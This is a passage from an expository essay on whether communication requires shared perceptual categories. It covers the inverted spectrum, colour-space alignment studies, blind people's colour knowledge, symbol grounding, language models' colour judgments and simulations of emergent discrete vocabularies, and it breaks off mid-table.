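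Putnam's examples count against the word-meaning claim for nouns like "water" and "elm", if meaning includes what a word refers to. The timber yard example also counts against the communication claim, because communication succeeds there even though perceptual categories don't match. Quine's rabbit example doesn't weaken either claim much, if successful communication means acting together successfully.

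Only Gauker's argument applies to the naming claim. If he is right, "red" doesn't express a category that the speaker had before learning the word. But that would change the explanation of the World Color Survey's findings more than the findings themselves, because they describe how people apply words to colour chips and would be the same whether the categories or the words came first.

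## Whether speakers need the same perceptual space

The categorisation account explains communication as a match between the speaker's categories and the listener's. The players in Jäger and van Rooij's model share a colour space, and Alice and Bob in Wentworth and Lorell's model observe the same features. Yet colour-blind people use the words "red" and "green" every day, people blind from birth talk about the colours of their clothes, and language models trained only on text can describe a sunset. Either these speakers communicate in a way the account leaves out, or speakers need to share less than a perceptual space.

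### The inverted spectrum

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* credits John Locke with the first explicit version of the inverted spectrum puzzle. In 1689 Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and they would sort flowers the same way, so Locke concluded that nobody could ever discover the difference.

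Suppose that a shade x looks to Bob the way 1 − x looks to Alice, and that Bob learned his words from the same cups as everyone else. When Alice asks for the dark cup, the word makes Bob think of an experience that Alice would call light. But dark cups give Bob that experience, so he brings the right one, unlike the earlier listener who attached the words for greys in reverse order and guessed wrongly. The inversion affects both how Bob learned the word and how he applies it, and the two effects cancel out.

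The same holds for any space. Let e_A(c) be Alice's experience of a colour chip c, and e_B(c) be Bob's. Suppose that e_B(c) = f(e_A(c)), where f preserves distances, so that d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b) for any two experiences a and b. Any two chips are then as far apart for Bob as for Alice. They will judge the same colours similar, have the same nearest prototype for every chip, and draw the same boundaries, so no exchange of labels could reveal any difference between their experiences.

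Distances matter because people have to apply words to shades that nobody taught them. Suppose Alice and Bob both learn "dark" from a shade of 0.2 and "light" from a shade of 0.8. Alice's sense of distance follows the scale, so her boundary is at 0.5. Bob's space places a shade x at x², so he sees smaller differences between dark shades and larger ones between light shades. His prototypes are at 0.04 and 0.64, and their midpoint, 0.34, corresponds to a shade of √0.34 ≈ 0.583. He and Alice disagree about the shades between 0.5 and 0.583, which make up about 8% of the scale. If both learn a third word from a shade of 0.5, they disagree about only 5% of the scale. So people with somewhat different spaces can still communicate, and sharing more examples brings their categories closer together.

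### Why colour space resists inversion

Real colour space may not allow Locke's inversion, because it is lopsided. In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, the vision scientist Stephen Palmer worked out which inversions could escape notice. A simple colour circle allows many. Someone who saw the rainbow in reverse would experience purple when looking at red things and blue when looking at orange ones. They would still say that red is more like orange than like green, because they would be experiencing purple, blue and yellowish green, and purple is more like blue than like yellowish green. Rotating the circle, or reflecting it about any line through its centre, also preserves all the similarities.

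But people can report more about colours than how similar they are. They can find a red with no trace of yellow or blue in it, whereas every orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow. Only red, yellow, green and blue have such pure shades. The person with the reversed rainbow would call some purple pure and no red pure, so other speakers could detect the reversal. If pure hues can change places only with each other, eight transformations of the circle remain, including the one that changes nothing.

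Lightness rules out most of these inversions. The most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person who had only those two colours exchanged would say that blue was lighter. Palmer finds three inversions that pass this test. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges both blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all these exchanges.

Palmer considers the exchange of red with green the most plausible inversion, and argues that some people may have it. In one genetic form of red-green colour blindness, the eye's long-wavelength cones contain the pigment that belongs in the medium-wavelength cones. In another form, the reverse happens. Someone who inherited both would have the two pigments exchanged and would not be colour-blind, but the signal that distinguishes red from green would be reversed. Nobody has found such a person. Palmer infers that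 if these people exist, their inversion must be very hard to detect. But their brains might also learn to interpret the exchanged signals in the usual way, and then their experience of colour would not be inverted.

Even an exchange of red and green might be detectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, and that dark yellow looks brown while dark blue still looks blue. Colour vocabularies are also asymmetric. According to Palmer, some languages have a basic word for both red and yellow, but few or none have one for both green and yellow. If this is because of how the colours look, a person who sees red and green exchanged should find the usual grouping strange.

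Philosophers looking for an undetectable inversion have therefore turned to simpler cases, such as creatures that see only shades of grey. The asymmetry matters for communication because it gives each colour its own pattern of distances to the others. Two people could in principle use these patterns to find out which of their experiences correspond, without using any words for them.

### Matching colours without labels

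For example, suppose that for Alice red and orange are 1 unit apart, orange and green 4, and red and green 5. Bob has three experiences, X, Y and Z, with distances of 5 between X and Y, 1 between Y and Z, and 4 between X and Z. Only one way of matching his experiences to her colours preserves the distances, with Y as red, Z as orange and X as green. If all three distances were equal, all six matchings would preserve them.

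Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours. They collected similarity judgments online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had difficulty with red and green. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time to estimate a space for the group. They then used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport to match the colours of two groups. In its basic form, this looks for the values of Γ that minimise

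Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl.

Here D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in one group's space, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l in the other's, and Γ_ik is how strongly the method pairs colour i with colour k. The sum is small when the method matches pairs of colours in one space to pairs that are equally far apart in the other. The researchers checked which colour was which only after the matching was complete.

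| Groups compared | Correlation of distances | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The percentages are averages over 20 random choices of groups, and each correlation comes from one of those choices. People with typical vision evidently have spaces similar enough for the method to find the right matches from distances alone. The method failed almost completely between typical and colour-blind groups, although their distances were fairly highly correlated. Kawakita and colleagues think this is because reddish and greenish colours are close together for colour-blind people.

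Colour-blind people talk about colour with everyone else, so communication can't depend on closely matching perceptual spaces. Shared labels can make up for part of the mismatch, because a colour-blind person learns from other people which things they call red. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people associate colours with much the same emotions as other people do, whether they see the colours or just read their names. But a label can't restore a distinction that the listener can't see. If a red cup and a green cup look exactly alike to someone who is asked for the red one, they have to guess.

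These results are limited to groups, and individuals with typical vision also differ in which colours they find similar. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 judgments from each person to compare individuals. They also acknowledge that people may draw on their knowledge of words when they judge similarity. If so, a shared language may have helped to produce the match, even though the matching method used no labels. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues found that young children and adults largely agree on which colours are similar, according to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025). This makes it less likely that the match depends on long experience with colour words. Brain activity provides further evidence, since researchers can tell which colour a person is seeing by comparing their brain activity with that of other people, according to the University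 of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*.

The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects that a matching structure doesn't prove matching experiences. He points out that language models can also produce a structure that matches people's, but this doesn't mean they have conscious experiences of colour. Kawakita and colleagues agree, treating a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. The objection matters for theories of consciousness but not for the categorisation account, which requires only that people draw the same boundaries between things.

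The method can also match concepts across very different sources of information. In 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love showed that a concept's pattern of similarities to other concepts in text resembles its pattern in images or sound, so a learner could match the word "cat" with pictures of cats without anyone pointing one out. They found that matching gets easier as the number of concepts grows. Pairing ten concepts correctly means choosing among 10! possibilities, which takes about 22 bits of information, and there are 45 distances between concepts to supply it. Pairing 93 concepts takes about 479 bits, but there are 4,278 distances, so each has to supply much less. This exaggerates the advantage, since the distances aren't independent, but it suggests how children might work out what some words mean without having them explained.

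### How far ordinary concepts differ

People's perceptual spaces may match unusually well for colour. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between people in the concepts behind common nouns. They asked 1,799 Americans which of two animals or politicians a third was more like, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so the answers weren't random.

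The researchers then grouped people with similar answers into clusters. Their statistical model used more clusters only when they were needed to explain the answers, and it accounted for how often people contradicted themselves. With about 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The researchers estimated that at least 10 to 30 versions exist in the whole population, based on how many clusters contained only one or a few people. The chance that two random people had the same version was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians. In another experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the number of versions was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but many disagreed about whether they are graceful.

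Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%. These figures can't simply be the share of matching answers, because if a fraction p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than a half. The clusters are therefore better evidence than the agreement figures.

Speakers seldom notice the differences. People expected about two-thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, almost regardless of how many actually did. Even people who gave rare answers thought they were in the majority. This is a problem for Warglien and Gärdenfors's view that minds have met when both people believe they understand each other, because people seem to believe this by default. *Avoiding Conflict* makes the related point that people can behave alike even when their concepts differ in structure.

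These differences harm communication less than one would expect from the numbers. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale will still apply "penguin" to the same birds, because nothing else looks much like one. The cluster version of the account predicts this. Disagreement matters more when people use a word to draw conclusions. Two voters can both know exactly who "Joe Biden" refers to and still mislead each other by saying that another candidate is like him.

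### What blind people know about colour

A person blind from birth has no colour space to match with anyone's. Locke thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would never really understand colour. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this idea. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) reports that blind people understand as well as sighted people do that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In the study, both groups also expected two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, because a stop sign's colour has a purpose. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow.

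Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who went blind early in life tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They must have learned this at least partly from language, and the weaker effect suggests that sight strengthens the association.

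Other tests show larger gaps between blind and sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but this knowledge didn't affect which ones seemed alike when they sorted them into groups.

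Bedny's group found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about animals' colour, even though colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions, they should know colour best. They seemed instead to work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. This works well for shape and skin, which an animal tends to share with its relatives, but not for colour. So language may be better at passing on general principles, from which people can infer a great deal, than a long list of separate facts.

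Blind people can use colour words successfully, for much the same reason that a customer who can't tell elm from beech can order beech. If a blind woman asks a shop assistant for a red scarf, she will probably get one, because the assistant can recognise red. She only needs to know what other people will think of a red scarf.

### Connecting words with things

The customer can rely on the assistant because the assistant has learned what red things look like. In 1990 Harnad imagined a learner without this kind of experience, who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols that needed definitions, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to people who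 interpret them.

Harnad's solution, which he later also used for abstract words, was that people learn some words through the senses and the rest from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn to recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one. Harnad and several colleagues later analysed dictionaries to find how many words people would need to start with. They reported in 2016 that about 1% of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the others. Many different sets of words would do, so people don't need to start from the same ones.

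Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad had earlier simulated the benefits of learning from descriptions. Their virtual creatures lived among mushrooms:

1. The creatures could eat mushrooms with one feature, such as black spots, and had to remember the location of mushrooms with another, such as a dark stalk. They learned both categories by trial and error, with feedback on their mistakes. Cangelosi and Harnad called this "toil".
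2. If a mushroom had both features, a creature should also return to it later. Some creatures had to learn this new category by more toil. Others learned it by "theft", from overhearing a combination of the names for the first two categories.
3. Creatures that gathered more successfully had more offspring, and those that learned by theft always displaced those that learned by toil.

The simulation shows why learning from other people's words is useful once some words are grounded. But the result depends a good deal on the design, because the new category was an exact combination of two that the creatures already knew. A description can fully convey such a category, but it conveys much less about the taste of coffee or a particular person's face, which the creatures would have had to learn by toil.

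Harnad's argument also leaves open who has to do the toil. His learner has only a dictionary, but real speakers belong to a community. A blind speaker's colour words ultimately depend on other people's perceptual categories. Roads and Love's result suggests that a learner with a dictionary and eyes could work out which word goes with which thing without any labelled examples, if the words in the dictionary have the same pattern of similarities as the things they stand for. The learner would still need the eyes, because without them there would be nothing to match the words with.

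### What text alone can teach

Language models can learn from far more text than any person could read, so researchers can use them to test how much of the pattern is present in words. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked versions of GPT to rate the similarity of colours, pitches, levels of loudness, consonants, tastes and the timbres of instruments from written descriptions. The ratings correlated with people's in all six domains. The researchers used them to reconstruct the colour circle and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4 had also learned from images, but this didn't necessarily improve its judgments about vision.

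Kawakita's group applied their matching method to GPT-4, using the same 93 colours. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that GPT-4's colour space could be matched with that of people with typical vision. According to blu3mo's summary of the paper, 85 of the 93 colours (91.4%) matched. The spaces of colour-blind people matched GPT-4's at a rate of only 1.1%, and matched those of people with typical vision at 7.5%. By this measure, GPT-4's colour space is more like that of people with typical vision than colour-blind people's spaces are.

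This comparison favours GPT-4, which received each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue light. These codes are positions in a three-dimensional space, so GPT-4 didn't have to infer the space from the relations between words. It still had to learn how distances in that space correspond to how different two colours look to people. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so the result doesn't clearly show what a model can learn from text alone.

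It is less mysterious that a text-trained model can arrange things on a circle than it may seem. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how models come to place the months of the year on one. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these frequencies therefore has the same pattern for every month, just shifted along. The main patterns of variation in such a table are waves that run round the year, and the two longest give month k the coordinates

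(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12)).

These twelve points lie on a circle. The model needs no experience of seasons, because the people who wrote the text had it. Colours may fit this rule less well. Writers often mention red and green together because they contrast, which would make them closer in the model than they look to people.

Text conveys other aspects of experience less well. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models' ratings were close to people's on features that have little to do with the senses, such as how emotional a word is. They were less close on how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, and least close on how people use their bodies to interact with it. Models also trained on images did better on visual features. This is compatible with Marjieh's results, because people often write about which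 colours or notes are alike but seldom mention what they do with their hands when they pick up a flower, since every reader knows.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) concludes that current models that can process images get broad colour categories right but fail to capture people's more exact agreement about shades. Its task comes from a board game in which players connect words with squares on a large board of colours. For "pumpkin", a model chose a square next to the one most people chose. But models chose green for wheat and pink for ruby, and they fell back on one particular blue square for apples and toads. That last mistake seems to reflect trouble using the board rather than a false idea about apples.

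### Whether language shapes the space

The discussion so far has treated perception as something people have before they start to talk. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that language also influences perception. They regard a vocabulary as a compressed description of the world as humans experience it, and many generations have worked out that description together. Each new speaker gets thousands of categories that they could hardly have invented alone. Exact numbers are their clearest example. Few people could invent number words, but almost everyone can learn them, and people without such words have trouble representing exact quantities even in a society that uses numbers.

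If this is right, speakers may have matching categories partly because they learned the same words. Lupyan and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names. They also cite a study of people who had lost language through brain damage and had difficulty seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. These people could presumably still see red, but they had trouble attending to colour and ignoring everything else, which a word like "red" helps people to do. Brain damage can affect other abilities as well as language, so this is weaker evidence than the learning experiments.

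Other researchers argue that language serves only to communicate thoughts, because the brain areas that process sentences aren't active when people do arithmetic or reason about other minds without words. Lupyan and colleagues reply that people can depend on language while learning a skill and use other parts of the brain for it later. Both sides could accept that communication aligns people's categories. The categorisation account doesn't need those categories to exist before language, and Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, study how language models might develop human-like ones. But if shared words produce the match between categories, the match can't also explain how the words came to be shared. Both would need an explanation like Lewis's signalling game, in which codes and categories develop together.

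### What perception adds

People and machines that lack the perceptions can thus learn much of the structure of a perceptual space from words. Words can convey that orange lies between red and yellow, that colours form a circle, and that two bananas are probably the same colour. They convey detail within a category less well. *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description align* (Liao, Sawayama and Xiao, 2024) compared how people judged pictures by eye with how they described them. The judgments and descriptions matched for broad categories but not for individual pictures.

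*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that artificial vision networks whose training included language matched people's judgments of individual objects more precisely than networks that learned from images alone, which could still capture the broad categories. But all these networks received pictures, which supplied the visible differences between objects. Some networks may have learned from language which of those differences people care about.

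Perception also lets someone apply a word to a thing that nobody has described. A language model may correctly classify crimson as a kind of red, and a blind customer may know that a crimson scarf would go badly with an orange coat, but neither can identify the colour of an unlabelled scarf without a camera, a measuring instrument or somebody else's eyes. A conversation about scarves doesn't require this ability, but handing over the right scarf requires at least one person or device that draws the boundary between red and other colours roughly where the rest of the community does.

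## Whether messages have to be discrete

A customer who wants a scarf of an exact shade can hold up a thread of that colour instead of naming it. Colour samples vary as continuously as colours do, and they are more precise than "red" or "crimson". Speakers can also vary their speech continuously, for example by stretching the vowel in "tiny" to suggest how small a thing is. But people rely mainly on discrete words, even for colours. If continuous signals would do as well, anyone who explains communication as categorisation also has to explain what labels add.

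### Whistling about colours

Chen and colleagues gave people a way of signalling that didn't force them to use anything like words. Twenty-five pairs of English speakers played an online game with a simulated slide whistle, drawn as an alien's trunk, which they stretched or shortened to change the pitch. They had to communicate 40 equally light colours from the World Color Survey's chart:

1. Each player learned the same five whistles for five of the colours. Similar colours did not have similar whistles.
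2. One partner saw a colour and whistled. The other chose a colour from a wheel, and both then saw the right colour and the guess. They earned more the closer the guess was.
3. The partners swapped roles every five rounds, until each had been the whistler 40 times.

The average score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would earn about 0.5, and pairs improved as they played. Most people's whistles formed clusters, most often five, which were usually centred on the whistles they had learned at the start. But similar colours also came to have similar whistles, which Chen and colleagues call systematicity. For 46 of the 50 players, this pattern was stronger than chance would predict. Some players joined the whistles for red and yellow to signal orange, and others varied a whistle's length to show how far a colour was from the one they had learned.

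Players with more clustered whistles communicated better (the correlation was 0.42 or 0.50, depending on the measure of clustering), and success correlated more strongly with how systematic the whistles were (0.73). When the researchers considered all the measures together, systematicity and the similarity between partners' whistles still predicted success, but clustering did not. The researchers suggest that clusters may help people learn and remember signals more than they help listeners understand them.

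This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The study was exploratory, and the two properties overlap, because a code with one cluster for each range of colours also counts as fairly systematic. The five initial whistles may have pushed people towards clusters, so the experiment can't show whether discrete signals would appear without them. It does show that people use the continuous variation in a signal when it is available.

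### Triangles passed from learner to learner

If labels mainly help people to learn, a code should become more categorical as it passes from one learner to the next. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, tested this with triangles, which have no obvious categories. They made each triangle from three random points in a square, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁵ different triangles. The first participant in each of four chains studied 48 triangles with random, made-up names and then typed names for 96 new ones. The next participant learned from half of these answers, and so on for ten generations.

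By the tenth generation, three of the chains had only six or seven names for Carr and colleagues' 48 test triangles, with each name covering a group such as "very thin" or "large and open". The fourth chain used a single name, *mika*, for every triangle, which made its language very easy to learn but useless for telling triangles apart. The boundaries between groups differed from chain to chain, but the names usually depended on a triangle's shape and size, not its position or orientation.

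In a second experiment, participants could use each name at most three times for the triangles that the next person would learn from. This kept the number of names high, but the names hardly became more orderly. In a third experiment, participants worked in pairs, where one named a triangle and the other had to pick it out from six. More names survived than in the first experiment, and the languages still became easier to learn. The average difference between the names given by successive generations fell from 80% to 50%, compared with a fall from 80% to 66% in the second experiment.

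Some of the pairs' names had parts with their own meaning. In one chain, names containing *piku* usually meant small or thin triangles, and the three thinnest were called *pikupiku*. Even so, the most successful pair identified only 46 of 96 triangles, compared with 16 expected from guessing.

Learning therefore reduces the number of categories, and the need to communicate keeps it from falling too far. The compression account describes the same balance between complexity and accuracy. But the participants typed their labels, so their signals consisted of letters from the start. The experiment helps to explain how people divide up a continuous space when they have labels, but not why they use labels instead of something continuous.

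### Shared words without shared categories

Simulations can follow the same process in a larger group. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto (2008), in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, designed a "category game" for a population of typically 100 players, who perceive numbers between 0 and 1. At the beginning, each player has one category that covers the whole range, and no words. A round proceeds as follows:

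1. Two players see two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart, and the speaker chooses one of them as the topic.
2. If both numbers belong to the same one of the speaker's categories, the speaker splits it halfway between them. Each half keeps the old words and gains a new one.
3. The speaker says the word that last succeeded for the topic's category, or the newest word if none has succeeded yet.
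4. If the hearer picks the right number, both players delete every other word for that category. If not, the speaker points at the topic, and the hearer adds the word to the category that contains it.

After about 500 rounds per player, success exceeded 80% in every simulation and 90% in most. Yet the players' perceptual categories matched poorly, with an average match between two players of only 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means identical boundaries. Boundaries between categories with different names matched much better, at over 0.9.

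Players end up with fewer named categories than perceptual ones because words spread between neighbouring categories. Suppose one player has a boundary at 0.50 and another has one at 0.53. If the first player calls the category above 0.50 "blue" and uses the word for 0.51, the second may learn it as the name of the category below 0.53. When this happens repeatedly, several small categories come to share the name "blue", and the boundaries between them stop mattering for communication. Players with sharper perception form more perceptual categories, but Puglisi and colleagues found that the number of named categories stayed small however finely the players could perceive. A state with several named categories is temporary, but it changes so slowly that it looks permanent.

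The category game weakens one requirement of the categorisation account. People need matching boundaries only between things they name differently, and can privately divide each named region however they like. But words are discrete by assumption, as in the triangle experiments.

### How a continuous signal breaks up

*Discretisation and Continuity*, by Lieck, Wall and Rohrmeier, does not assume that messages are discrete. In its simulation of two agents, signals and meanings could take any value on continuous scales. Each signal reached the receiver with random noise, and both agents received a smaller reward the further the receiver's interpretation was from the sender's meaning. In each round of learning, the agents exchanged 10,000 signals and then adjusted their behaviour to favour what had brought larger rewards.

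When signals and meanings both lay on a simple line, the agents often learned the ideal code, in which neighbouring signals have neighbouring meanings all the way along. It contains no labels. The signals split into separate groups in three kinds of situation:

- The agents sometimes settled early on a poor convention, for example by using signals from the wrong end of the scale for one end of the range of meanings. The code then had a break in it. Such codes were very stable, because small changes made communication worse. More noise made the agents less likely to get stuck in this way.
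- In a world with two separate clusters of things to talk about, the agents used one range of signals for each cluster and left a gap between the two ranges. Within each range, the signals still varied continuously with the meanings.
- The signals could have a different shape from the meanings. If signals form a circle and meanings a line, a continuous code brings the two ends of the line together on the circle, so a little noise can turn one extreme into the other. The agents avoided this by leaving part of the circle unused.

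Discreteness therefore doesn't have to be useful. With the poor convention, it is an accident, and the agents would do better without it. A mismatch in shape also doesn't always create a gap. Hues form a circle and pitches form a line, but if someone whistles a different pitch for each hue, the highest and lowest notes stand for almost the same hue, and noise does no harm there. Lieck and colleagues think real signals and meanings have far more complicated shapes, so mismatches should be common, but their simulations don't show how much of the discreteness of language comes from these mismatches.

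The agents in these simulations sent only one signal at a time, which leaves out what may be the main advantage of labels. Suppose a speaker communicates a shade of grey by whistling a pitch on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the listener mishears pitches with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025. The speaker could instead use four evenly spaced pitches as labels for the four quarters of the scale. The listener would hardly ever confuse these pitches but would lose all the detail within a quarter.

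With a single whistle, the continuous code is better. With several whistles, a speaker using the continuous code can repeat the pitch, so that the listener can average out the noise. A speaker using labels can name a quarter, then a quarter of that quarter, and so on. The mean squared errors, including the rare cases in which the listener confuses two labels, are as follows:

| Whistles | Repeating a continuous pitch | Combining four labels |
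|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.00006 |

Repeating a whistle divides the error by the number of whistles, while each extra label divides the error from missing detail by 16. With two whistles, combining a label with a continuous signal does even better. If the first whistle labels a quarter of the range of shades and the second whistle's pitch shows where in that quarter the shade lies, the error falls to about 0.0002. People combine labels and continuous signals in speech when they stretch a vowel in a word, as did the players who used a whistle's length to adjust the meaning of a familiar signal.

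### Networks with a smoother channel

Chaabouni and colleagues proposed in 2021 that discreteness also explains why colour vocabularies are simple and efficient. They trained pairs of neural networks on a game with the 330 survey chips. The speaker received a chip's position in colour space and sent one of 1,024 words. The listener received the word and two chips, and had to choose the chip the speaker had been given. The researchers varied how different the two chips had to be, and kept the 60 runs in which the networks succeeded at least 95% of the time.

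The resulting vocabularies had a complexity of 0.84 to 2.8 bits, similar to human languages, and were close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. The networks had enough words to name every chip separately, which would have taken 8.4 bits. Greater complexity would also have helped them, as Chaabouni and colleagues showed by using a clustering algorithm to construct vocabularies that never failed. The table compares these with the networks' most successful vocabularies in three of the seven versions of the game:

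| Smallest difference between the chips | Networks' complexity | Networks' success | Complexity of the simplest perfect vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.50 bits | 95.5% | 5.39 bits |
| Medium | 2.68 bits | 98.8% | 3.75 bits |
| Large | 2.24 bits | 98.8% | 3.12 bits |

The best success rates in all seven versions were between 95% and 99%, though the lower end is partly a result of discarding less successful runs. A small loss in success came with a large reduction in complexity, even though training did not reward the networks for simplicity.

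To find out whether the discrete channel was responsible, the researchers made it smoother during training. If a speaker network gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a fully discrete channel transmits one of them, while a smooth channel transmits a blend of all three. A setting called temperature controls how even the blend is. Ignoring random noise, the words' weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at a temperature of 10. Networks trained with smoother channels developed more complex vocabularies, and at a temperature of 10 the vocabularies were also clearly less efficient.

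More of the fully discrete runs failed, which the researchers attribute to a stronger pressure for simple codes. If they are right, discarding the failed runs removed the simplest codes and probably made the difference in complexity look smaller than it was. A more serious limitation is that the researchers smoothed the channel only during training, and afterwards all the speakers sent single words. The experiment shows that learning through a discrete channel leads to simpler and more efficient vocabularies, but it didn't test agents that communicate with continuous messages.

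### Efficient vocabularies that no human would use

An efficient colour vocabulary may be unlike any human one. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial colour vocabularies by placing three to ten prototypes at random in colour space and making each word less likely to be used for colours further from its prototype. Nearly all were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages, yet 38% of them were unlike any language in the World Color Survey. This helps explain why Chaabouni and colleagues' networks could be as efficient as people even though some of their categories differed from human ones.

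Carlsson and colleagues looked for a process that would produce efficient, human-like vocabularies. In each generation of their simulation, a new speaker network learned from colours that the previous speaker had named, and a new listener learned from the new speaker. The two then played a game in which the reward was higher the closer the listener's guess was to the speaker's colour. Finally, the speaker named 300 colours for the next generation to learn from. The resulting vocabularies were at least as efficient as the random ones and more like those of human languages. Even when the networks could use 100 words, the complexity of their vocabularies stayed within the human range. Neither learning alone nor communication alone produced this combination as clearly, which agrees with the results for the names for triangles.

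A more direct method is to reward agents for efficiency. According to Carlsson and colleagues, Mycal Tucker and others did this in 2022 and obtained colour vocabularies that were almost perfectly efficient and resembled human ones. *Towards human-like emergent communication via utility, informativeness, and complexity*, published by Tucker and colleagues in 2025, is a broader version in which agents had to balance the three things in the title. These experiments show what the balance leads to, but because the researchers built it in, the experiments can't show that communication alone would produce it.

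Success in a game doesn't guarantee human-like categories either. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first taught networks English colour words from human data, then had them play a game in which the listener picked one of three colours. The listener's accuracy rose from 87% to 94%, but the words drifted away from their English meanings. The average convexity of the categories fell from 0.60 to 0.24, where 1 is perfectly convex.

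The game rewarded the networks for distinguishing three colours and not for guessing close to the right one, so the reason categories become convex in the colour game didn't apply. A fixed pair could also develop private uses of words. When the speaker had to communicate with 30 listeners in turn, convexity ended at 0.31, close to the 0.32 that Zhang and colleagues measured for people. (The human figure is much lower than those from the World Color Survey, probably because it includes every use of a word in context, where speakers may call a purple "blue".) Word meanings seem to stay simpler when a speaker has to be understood by many listeners rather than one.

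### Colour words in language models

Language models already have a human vocabulary, so researchers can compare the words they have learned with the categories they tend to form. In a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 models from six families to name the 330 colour chips in English. They presented each colour as amounts of red, green and blue light or, where a model could process images, as a coloured square.

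The models differed widely, and many had simpler vocabularies than English speakers. Larger models did better, especially those trained to follow instructions. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of its Gemma 3 came closest to English. Meta's Llama 3.3 did less well, despite its 70 billion parameters and instruction training. Showing the colours as images helped small models but not large ones. All the models had trouble when the researchers gave the colours as CIELAB coordinates, although these represent human perception better than amounts of light do.

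A model that names colours as English speakers do might only be repeating what it has read. To test this, the researchers had four of the larger models learn invented words such as "tovo" and "feglu". The prompt contained examples of words paired with three numbers, labelled as features, and did not mention colour. The model then chose a word for each of the 330 chips, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. The first vocabulary in each chain of generations was random and had between 2 and 14 words. The researchers copied this design from a 2013 experiment by Jing Xu and colleagues, in which chains of people turned random vocabularies into ones like those of the World Color Survey.

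The models' vocabularies also became more efficient and more like human ones, mostly within about four generations. The results differed by model:

| Model | Vocabularies at the end of the chains | Effect of rotating the categories around the hue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | Efficient, with about the same range of complexity as human languages | Clearly less efficient and less human-like |
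| Gemma 3 27B | Efficient, but only at low complexity | Inconclusive |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Efficient, but only at low complexity | Inconclusive |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Efficient, but only at low complexity | Inconclusive |

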